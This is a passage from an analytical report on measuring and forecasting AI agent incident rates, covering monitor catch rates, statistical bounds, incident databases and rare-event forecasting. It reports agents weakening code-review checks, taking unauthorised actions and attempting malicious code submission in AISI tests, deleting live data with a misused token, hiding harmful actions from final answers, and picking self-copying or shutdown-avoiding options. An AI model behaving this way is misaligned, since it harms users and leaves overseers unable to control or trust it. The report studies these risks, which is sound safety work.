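If OpenAI monitored 20 million runs, combining the four records would give a little under one event per 1,000 runs, which is far from the rate in any single record. Nearly all the runs would be OpenAI's, but more than nine in ten of the events would be the objections that Tang and colleagues counted. The combined rate would also count false progress reports together with attempted attacks.

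Measured incident rates depend on how incidents are defined, even when researchers study many of the same sessions. Severe weakening of checks was about 35 times as common in *SWE-chat* as hard-to-reverse damage was in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. Merging unreviewed code counts as severe in the first analysis, but an agent can do it without breaking anything or drawing an objection from the developer.

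The choice of denominator can also change a comparison. Tang and colleagues found 2.6 times as many episodes per user message in code editors as in command-line tools. Calculated from the shares they report, the ratio per session is only about 1.3, because command-line sessions contain more messages. *SWE-chat* has about 59 tool calls per session (355,000 calls in 6,000 sessions). If each affected session had one severe case of weakened checks, the rate would be about one case per 3,100 calls.

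Calls are still an imperfect denominator, because an agent can weaken a check only if one exists. Many of the 8,600 sessions required no review. One user, whose projects had explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases. If only a fifth of sessions had a check to evade, the 1.9% rate would be 9.5% among those sessions.

The settings differ most of all. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to wrongly believe that they could not solve the challenge by the intended route. This resembles an environmental fault, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her objection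 is a good reason not to apply the 8.2% to office work, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since nobody had asked the agents to deceive the public.

### Missed incidents and false alarms

A monitor's alert rate can be far from the true incident rate. Let *p* be the share of runs that contain an incident, *s* the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and *a* the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is

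$$\text{flagged}=p\,s+(1-p)\,a$$

If 1 in 10,000 runs contains an incident, a monitor that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean runs would flag about 11 runs in 10,000, and about ten of them would be false alarms. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged run, but that doesn't reveal the incidents the monitor missed.

Small labelling errors also make the count of 11 hard-to-reverse episodes unreliable. Tang and colleagues compared their language model's severity labels with human experts' labels on 100 episodes, and the two agreed on 64%. Most disagreements probably concerned milder categories, but wrongly labelling just one episode in a thousand as hard to reverse would have added about 16 false cases, more than the 11 the model found.

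Measuring *s* requires a set of runs whose incidents are already known. METR's *MALT* (2025) notes the lack of such public sets for realistic agent work and adds 10,919 transcripts. OpenAI has a partial check of its monitor, which flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This suggests that the monitor catches the incidents people notice, but those are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

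At AISI, the agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July 2026, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. If the agents had used an ordinary connection, the recorded incident rate might have stayed at zero. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### What a clean record can show

A record with no incidents can still put a ceiling on the rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

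$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If no harm occurs in n independent runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. To support a claim that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, a company needs about 300,000 runs without harm.

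The other five models in AISI's test took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs combined, or about nine runs each. Nine runs are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the rate of unauthorised actions for a model that took none in nine runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs, so these results don't show that any of the other five was safer.

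Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

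Estimating a rate takes far more evidence than showing that it is below a given limit. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock's method requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. For deaths, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. The table applies these calculations to agents and shows how many runs a company would need if one incident occurred during them.

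| Harm rate per run | Clean runs needed to show it is no higher | Runs needed if one incident occurs | Runs needed to estimate it within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 9.6 million |

Large companies can reach these numbers, because agents run in parallel and cost much less than cars. Twenty million trajectories without an alert at the highest level would put the rate of such incidents below about 1 in 7 million, if the monitor caught them all. If it caught only one in a hundred, the bound would be about 1 in 67,000. Nobody can measure the monitor's catch rate on real cases of a kind of incident that has never occurred, so this uncertainty may be harder to reduce than the shortage of runs.

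The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% after a session without. That is a correlation of about 0.18. If it held between all sessions in a project, with about 12.6 sessions per project, then

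$$1+(12.6-1)\times 0.18\approx 3.1$$

The 20,574 sessions would then be only as informative as about 6,600 independent ones. If severe incidents cluster as much as minor problems do, a company would need roughly 900,000 clean runs instead of 300,000.

Combining several upper bounds causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. An analyst might use the rule of three to bound both the response probability and the uncaught share, then multiply the two bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the margin in each bound, so the product is more conservative than the stated 95% confidence level.

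### Limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test record implies about the future. They considered software that fails at a constant but unknown rate, and an observer with no prior knowledge of that rate. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

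$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives a 50% chance of no failure in the next thousand hours and a 9% chance of none in the next ten thousand. Much higher confidence requires strong prior beliefs, based on evidence such as a well-understood design or experience with very similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers could usually justify such beliefs.

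In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers raises a related objection to Kalra and Paddock. The contributor argues that everyone who builds a self-driving car takes precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to existing confidence, but still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove. The same reasoning applies to agents, where narrow permissions can justify more confidence than test runs alone. For example, if an agent's token can't delete volumes, developers don't need 300,000 clean runs to show that the agent won't delete one with that token.

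Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This problem is even harder for agent developers, because they replace the whole model every few months and much of the evidence from earlier models may no longer apply.

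Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a program's reliability depends on where it runs, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. OpenAI's alert rate may be accurate for its own engineers but wrong for a car rental company with badly documented credentials.

### From short runs to long ones

The 300,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 only for runs of similar length. Total risk grows with length to the power *k*, the shape parameter, so the bound for longer runs depends on *k*. If each clean run had 50 calls, a run of 5,000 calls would be 100 times as long. With a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), it would have 100 times the risk, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. With *k* at 0.6 the bound would be about 1 in 6,300, and with *k* at 2 about 1 in 10. The clean runs fit all three values equally well, because estimating *k*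 requires the timing of harmful events and these runs contain none.

Longer runs can also produce faults that never occur in short ones, such as a login that expires after an hour or a disk that the agent gradually fills. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI has acknowledged its tests missed unwanted behaviour later seen in a model built to work for very long periods.

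Incidents may also be harder to find in long runs. Tang and colleagues shortened long agent turns before their language model read them, keeping up to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones. They kept every user message in full, which reduces the problem, but the model still received less of what the agent had done. Developers can object only to what they notice, and Anthropic's data show that humans are less involved in complex tasks. A study that relies on objections could therefore find a lower incident rate in long sessions even if the agent's behaviour were the same.

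### Public incident databases

Public databases collect individual cases, and their totals are not rates. The number of reports in a year is roughly

$$\text{reports}=\text{exposure}\times\text{incident rate}\times\text{share reported}$$

A database that records only reports of incidents can't show how the incident rate has changed, because that also depends on how much work agents did and what share of incidents people reported. If reports doubled while agents did four times as much work, the incident rate would have halved, assuming the share reported stayed the same. If that share had also halved because journalists lost interest, the rate wouldn't have changed.

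Probably only a small and uneven share of incidents gets reported. Kalra and Paddock faced a similar problem with road crashes, which are much easier to notice than a misused credential. To allow for under-reporting, they used higher rates alongside the official ones, roughly doubling the crash rate (from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles) and raising the injury rate by about a third. Databases of AI incidents probably also miss minor cases more often than serious ones, so the cases they contain would be more serious on average than AI incidents as a whole.

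The PocketOS case became public because its founder, Crane, lost live data and wrote about it. If the deletion had been delayed for 48 hours, he might have cancelled it and told nobody. Large companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Some users never learn there is anything to report. In the Cornell experiment, agents left about half of their harmful behaviours out of their final answers.

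Ezell and colleagues point to aviation, healthcare and industry as examples of better reporting, because formal systems there collect near misses as well as accidents. AI incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information, so they usually lack the agent's working notes and browser history. Without these, an investigator often can't tell whether a fault preceded the harmful response. Publishing all of this data would expose private information, so Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and the companies using agents keep detailed records and give them to investigators on request.

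### What a usable record contains

To estimate the terms in the shared formula, a company has to record uneventful runs as well as incidents. The last column shows how much of this information Crane, Railway and the press made public about PocketOS.

| Item | What to record | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tool calls and hours across all runs, including clean ones | Not published |
| Run length | The call at which each fault, response and ending occurred | Not published |
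| Faults met | Each separate fault, its type and whether it cleared | A credential mismatch, known only from Crane and the agent |
| Response | Recovery, honest stop, harmless failure or harm | Harm, using a token created for another purpose |
| Severity | What the action damaged or could have damaged, and whether anyone could reverse it | Live data and backups deleted, but later recovered |
| Catch | Who or what stopped the action, and when | Nothing stopped it |

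Analysts could use these entries to calculate the fault rate, the response probability and the catch probability, and compare their values early and late in a run. Severity needs its own entry because a caught response can still be serious. In AISI's worst case, for example, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and only a volunteer's refusal to approve the code stopped it.

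A company also needs people to review a random sample of the runs that its monitor did not flag. If they found no incidents in 3,000 such runs, the rule of three would put the rate of missed incidents below 1 in 1,000. Across 20 million runs, there could still be up to 20,000 missed incidents.

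## What each view implies for future incident rates

Suppose a company knows how often its agents do harm in one-hour runs and wants to let them work for a whole day. People who disagree about what will happen often have different quantities in mind. Harm per run is the chance that a single job causes harm, which matters to the customer whose database the agent is editing. Harm per hour of work shows whether long runs are more dangerous than short ones for the same amount of work. Insurers and regulators have to plan for the total number of incidents across all agents. One of these numbers can fall while the other two rise.

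### A million hours of work

Assume that a one-hour run has a 0.1% risk of an uncaught harmful response, and that the expected number of such responses grows with run length to the power *k*. For a run of *L* hours, the expected number and the chance of at least one are

$$H=0.001\,L^k,\qquad P=1-e^{-H}$$

An eight-hour run carries eight to the power *k* times the risk of a one-hour run. That is about 3.5 times the risk if *k* is 0.6, 8 times if *k* is 1, and nearly 23 times if *k* is 1.5.

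| | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Rising risk (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in one eight-hour run | 0.35% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmful responses per 1,000 hours, in eight-hour runs | 0.44 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Total for a million hours, in eight-hour runs | 435 | 1,000 | 2,830 |
| Total for a million hours, in 40-hour runs | 229 | 1,000 | 6,320 |
| Total for a million eight-hour runs | 3,480 | 8,000 | 22,600 |

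A company that does a million one-hour runs would see 1,000 harmful responses on every view. If *k* is 0.6 and the company switches to eight-hour runs, the rate per run rises, but the rate per hour falls by more than half. The total falls to 435 if the company keeps the same total hours, but rises to 3,480 if it keeps the same number of runs. In the second case, it could truthfully report that its agents had become safer per hour even though incidents had more than tripled.

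These values of *k* are stand-ins. Ord considers 0.6 typical for task completion, which is a different measure from harm, and 1.5 is an illustration. The low totals for *k* = 0.6 also assume that risk falls within each run, rather than only appearing to fall because the riskiest runs drop out of the count.

Which view predicts the higher risk depends on the length of the runs the company measured. If it had measured a 0.8% risk in eight-hour runs and then shortened them to one hour, the predicted risk per run would be 0.23% under the falling view and 0.035% under the rising view.

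### How fast safety has to improve

Let *λ* be the expected number of uncaught harmful responses in a one-hour run. Under constant risk (*k* = 1), the expected number in a run of *L* hours is *λL*. If run length doubles every *D* months, *λ* must halve every *D* months to keep the expected number per run steady. For other values of *k*, each doubling of run length multiplies the expected number by 2 to the power *k*, so *λ* must halve every *D*/*k* months.

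Holding total incidents steady is harder, because the number of runs grows too. If that number doubles every *G* months, *λ* must halve every *T* months, where

$$\frac{1}{T}=\frac{k}{D}+\frac{1}{G}$$

Suppose that run length and the number of runs both double every year.

| Time in which *λ* must halve | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold harm per run steady | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
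| To hold total incidents steady | 7.5 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |

The three views differ less on total incidents than on the risk of a single run, because growth in the number of runs raises the total equally under each view. When deployment is expanding quickly, a regulator concerned with total incidents has less need to know *k* than a customer concerned with one long job.

Newer models can improve by this much, at least once. In OpenAI's test of blocked actions, GPT-6 Astra looked for a workaround less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If real harm fell by the same proportion, the reduction would offset about 1.8 doublings of run length under constant risk, 2.9 with *k* at 0.6, and 1.2 with *k* at 1.5. After that, developers would need another improvement of the same size.

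An agent that makes twice as many tool calls per hour encounters faults twice as often, so its harm per call must halve to keep *λ* constant.

### How long people let agents run

Exposure depends on what people ask an agent to do and how long they leave it alone, while METR's 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish. The horizon's doubling time therefore can't simply be used as *D* in this rule, and the rule doesn't necessarily require halving *λ* every few months.

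Anthropic compared METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with how long Claude Code works unattended in practice. METR put the model's horizon at nearly five hours of human work, whereas only about one in a thousand unattended stretches in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable because the first measures human time and the second measures the agent's own. The longest stretches lengthened smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced jumps. It suggests that growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed.

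Even within these records, the trend depends on which users the forecaster looks at. The longest stretches doubled about every four months while they were growing, but the median hardly changed.

The value of *k* determines which of the two matters more. If 999 stretches last 45 seconds each, one lasts 45 minutes, and each counts as a separate run, the long one takes up 5.7% of the working time. Under constant risk, it accounts for the same share of the expected harm. That share would be 1.2% with *k* at 0.6 and 32% with *k* at 1.5. If risk rises during a run, a small group of users who leave agents alone for a long time could account for much of the total expected harm.

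The size of tasks appears to be changing faster. According to OpenAI, more than 70% of users in May 2026 asked its coding agent Codex for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. That figure includes anyone who made one such request that month, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks that are long. The research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to Codex's own public code. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor's changes added up to an estimated 24 hours or more of unaided work. That output could come from one long run or dozens of short ones in parallel, and the three views lead to different predictions for the two cases.

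The number of users is also rising. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. At that rate, 50,000 users reach a million hours in one week, although they spend part of that time reading or thinking. By OpenAI's count, the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold from August 2025. These users may find it harder to recognise a dangerous command, so this growth could also lower the catch probability.

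### Which input matters most

A forecast needs a fault rate, a response probability, a catch probability and a value of *k*. To see which contributes most uncertainty, take a company that knows its agents' behaviour in runs of 100 tool calls and wants to predict runs of 800. The expected number of uncaught harmful responses is

$$100\,f\,q\,(1-c)\times 8^k$$

With *f* at 0.02, *q* at 0.05, *c* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, the result is 0.4 per run. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

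| Input | Range | Where the range comes from | Expected harmful responses | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate *f* | 0.008 to 0.056 | Tool errors in *BankerToolBench*, without and with terminal errors | 0.16 to 1.1 | 7 |
| Response probability *q* | 0.005 to 0.65 | Strong models checking a lost request; the Cornell faults that never cleared | 0.04 to 5.2 | 130 |
| Catch probability *c* | 0.89 to 0.14 | Anthropic's classifier; its human testers | 0.09 to 0.7 | 8 |
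| Shape parameter *k* | 0.6 to 1.5 | Task success; illustration | 0.17 to 1.1 | 6.5 |

The response probability is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. Much of its range reflects the kind of fault rather than the quality of the agent, so a forecaster can narrow it by finding out whether faults usually clear up and whether the agent can check what happened. If the forecaster knew nothing about the workplace, the fault rate would vary by a factor of more than 50, since reported tool error rates run from 0.3% to 16%.

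*k* matters more as the runs the company wants to predict get longer relative to the runs it measured. For runs 100 times as long, the high forecast is 63 times the low one. For runs about 220 times as long, *k* adds as much uncertainty as *q*.

Setting all four inputs to their low values and then to their high ones gives forecasts that differ by a factor of about 46,000, so a forecast that takes all its inputs from published studies is too uncertain to take seriously. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by counting uncaught harmful responses in its own short runs, which gives the product *f q* (1 − *c*) directly. As long as the model, tools and checks stay the same, *k* is then the only input left to guess.

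### Counts and damage

A forecast of the number of incidents is not enough to predict losses, because some incidents cost far more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects 1,000 incidents a year, of which 990 cost $100 each and 10 cost $50,000 each, for a total of $599,000. Preventing only the ten serious incidents would cut losses by 83%, though it would reduce the number of incidents by just 1%. Preventing half of the minor ones would cut losses by only 8%, despite nearly halving the number of incidents.

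Average damage may also rise as runs get longer, because people tend to give an agent the access it needs for the longer tasks they trust it with. If average damage also doubled every year, the company in the earlier example would have to halve *λ* every four months under constant risk, instead of every six, to keep its total losses steady.

### Why incidents come in clusters

Agents at thousands of companies run on a few models and connect to the same cloud services. If a model update doubles the probability of a harmful response to a fault, expected incidents double at every company that uses it. If a widely used login service goes down, agents at unrelated companies all encounter a fault at the same time and may react similarly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes that runs of one task may also succeed or fail together because a model may choose nearly the same words each time.

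A forecast that gives only the average doesn't show how much the monthly count can vary. If a company expects 12 incidents a month, and they occur independently at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A month with 24 or more incidents should then come about once in 57 years.

Now suppose that nine months out of ten average 8 incidents and the tenth, when a bad update or a long outage occurs, averages 48. The overall average is still 12. The variance of the monthly count is the mean plus the variance of the underlying rate:

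$$12+\bigl(0.9\times(8-12)^2+0.1\times(48-12)^2\bigr)=156$$

That is 13 times the Poisson value, which statisticians call overdispersion. About one month in ten now has 24 or more incidents. A company that sized its response team for 12 incidents a month would usually have people to spare but would occasionally face four times as many incidents as the team could handle. It could also miss the problem, because there is a 53% chance that any six months will include no month with 24 or more incidents.

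Rates of misbehaviour change while a model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four releases. The median swing during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users.

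### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict failures that never appeared in the test. Every prompt has some chance *p* of producing a given bad response, even if the model refuses almost every time. For many behaviours, a developer can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the bad response to occur.

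The method takes the ten highest values of *p* in the test and looks at how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. It converts each one into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other extremes, suggests that near the top of the range the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. Extending the line gives *Q*(*n*), the value of *p* that one prompt in *n* exceeds:

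$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The test results determine *C* and *α*. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a *p* above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a *p* above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a *p* above 1.7%. The developer has good reason to expect bad responses at that scale, although no test prompt produced one.

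Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

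The researchers also ran a test closer to how agents behave. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would lead the model to pick that answer were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does with real tools.

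The longest extrapolation in these experiments was three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can do badly on real prompts. They took prompts labeled "toxic" from a public collection of chats and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

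One cause is a rare kind of input that the test misses. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a simple agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of grids contain many traps. A test of 96 grids contains an average of 0.15 grids with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. A line fitted to scores from safe grids cannot predict what happens on these. PocketOS's token was a hazard of this sort, since a test on projects with properly restricted tokens would not have revealed it. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 on the grids, but they have tried it only on small models.

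For agents, the method also leaves two harder problems unsolved. First, it can't extrapolate to longer runs, because it contains no information about *k*. A developer could use it to go from a thousand one-hour runs to a million, but not to predict an eight-hour run. Second, *p* is much harder to calculate for a run than for a single reply, because each step depends on what the tools returned. A developer could instead repeat the run many times, but if harm occurs in one run in 10,000, seeing it once would take about 10,000 repeats of a single task, with the workspace restored each time.

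Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of samples this takes. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then reduce the weight of each bad output in proportion to how much more likely the alteration made it. This method, importance sampling, let them estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where their results were easiest to check, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

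This method is difficult to apply to long runs because an output's weight is the product of one factor per token. If the altered model differed from the original by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight would be off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. The experiments used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partly finished outputs and devotes more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Applying this to agents would mean copying the whole workspace at every pause, which is feasible in a simulation but not on a live system.

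Researchers also have to decide whether overestimating or underestimating incident rates is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of estimation methods depends on the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. A company deciding whether to give agents access to its only copy of some data should penalise underestimates more heavily.

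### Predictions checked after release

Unlike most researchers, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After the model's release, they counted misbehaviour in real traffic the same way. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

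The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. That error is more than three times the gap between the falling and rising views for an eight-hour run. Most of it came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can fix. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay as it was for the previous model, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

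The method simulates one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how risk develops over hundreds of tool calls. To adapt it to coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using records of the original run and a copy of the code. They made sure to reproduce outages and dropped connections, because they had noticed that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. When a model was given a real run and a simulated one, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. The simulations are still likely to miss very rare harm, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

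### Published forecasts of incidents

Other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, but for AI even the analysis of past incidents is at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The easiest way to forecast AI incidents is to extend the trend in a public database. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,460 when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) appeared in April 2026. It grew by about 260 incidents in six months, and at that rate would grow by about 520 a year.

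Extending that line assumes that people will keep reporting the same share of incidents. Yet 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the database's submissions, so the total could change if a few of them stopped contributing. The OECD's monitor, which uses a language model to classify events, listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes dividing counts by a measure of how much people use each kind of system, correcting for reporting delays, and using search trends to allow for bursts of public attention. Dividing by use would turn the counts into rates, but those rates would be no more accurate than the measure of use.

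*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database limited to agents, has the same problem. It contains 487 records, and the agent itself acted in 380 of them. It includes some security tests as well as real events and has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2028 a quarter of companies' security breaches will trace back to the abuse of AI agents, with poorly managed machine permissions as the root cause (张, 2026, *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用*). The share could reach a quarter because agents cause more breaches or because other causes become rarer. It could also do so while each agent becomes much safer, if the number of agents grows a hundredfold. "Abuse" also suggests attackers, whom the definition of an environmental fault excludes.

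The most careful published forecasts concern disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and others estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median estimate was 62%. If such an event occurs, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors could include agents reacting badly to faults.

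Multiplying these medians gives a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though this is only a rough guide to what any one expert believes. The implied risk stays between about 3% and 5% a year. Under the break-even rule, for yearly risk to hold steady over the next 24 years, disasters per hour of AI work must halve about as often as the amount of AI work doubles.
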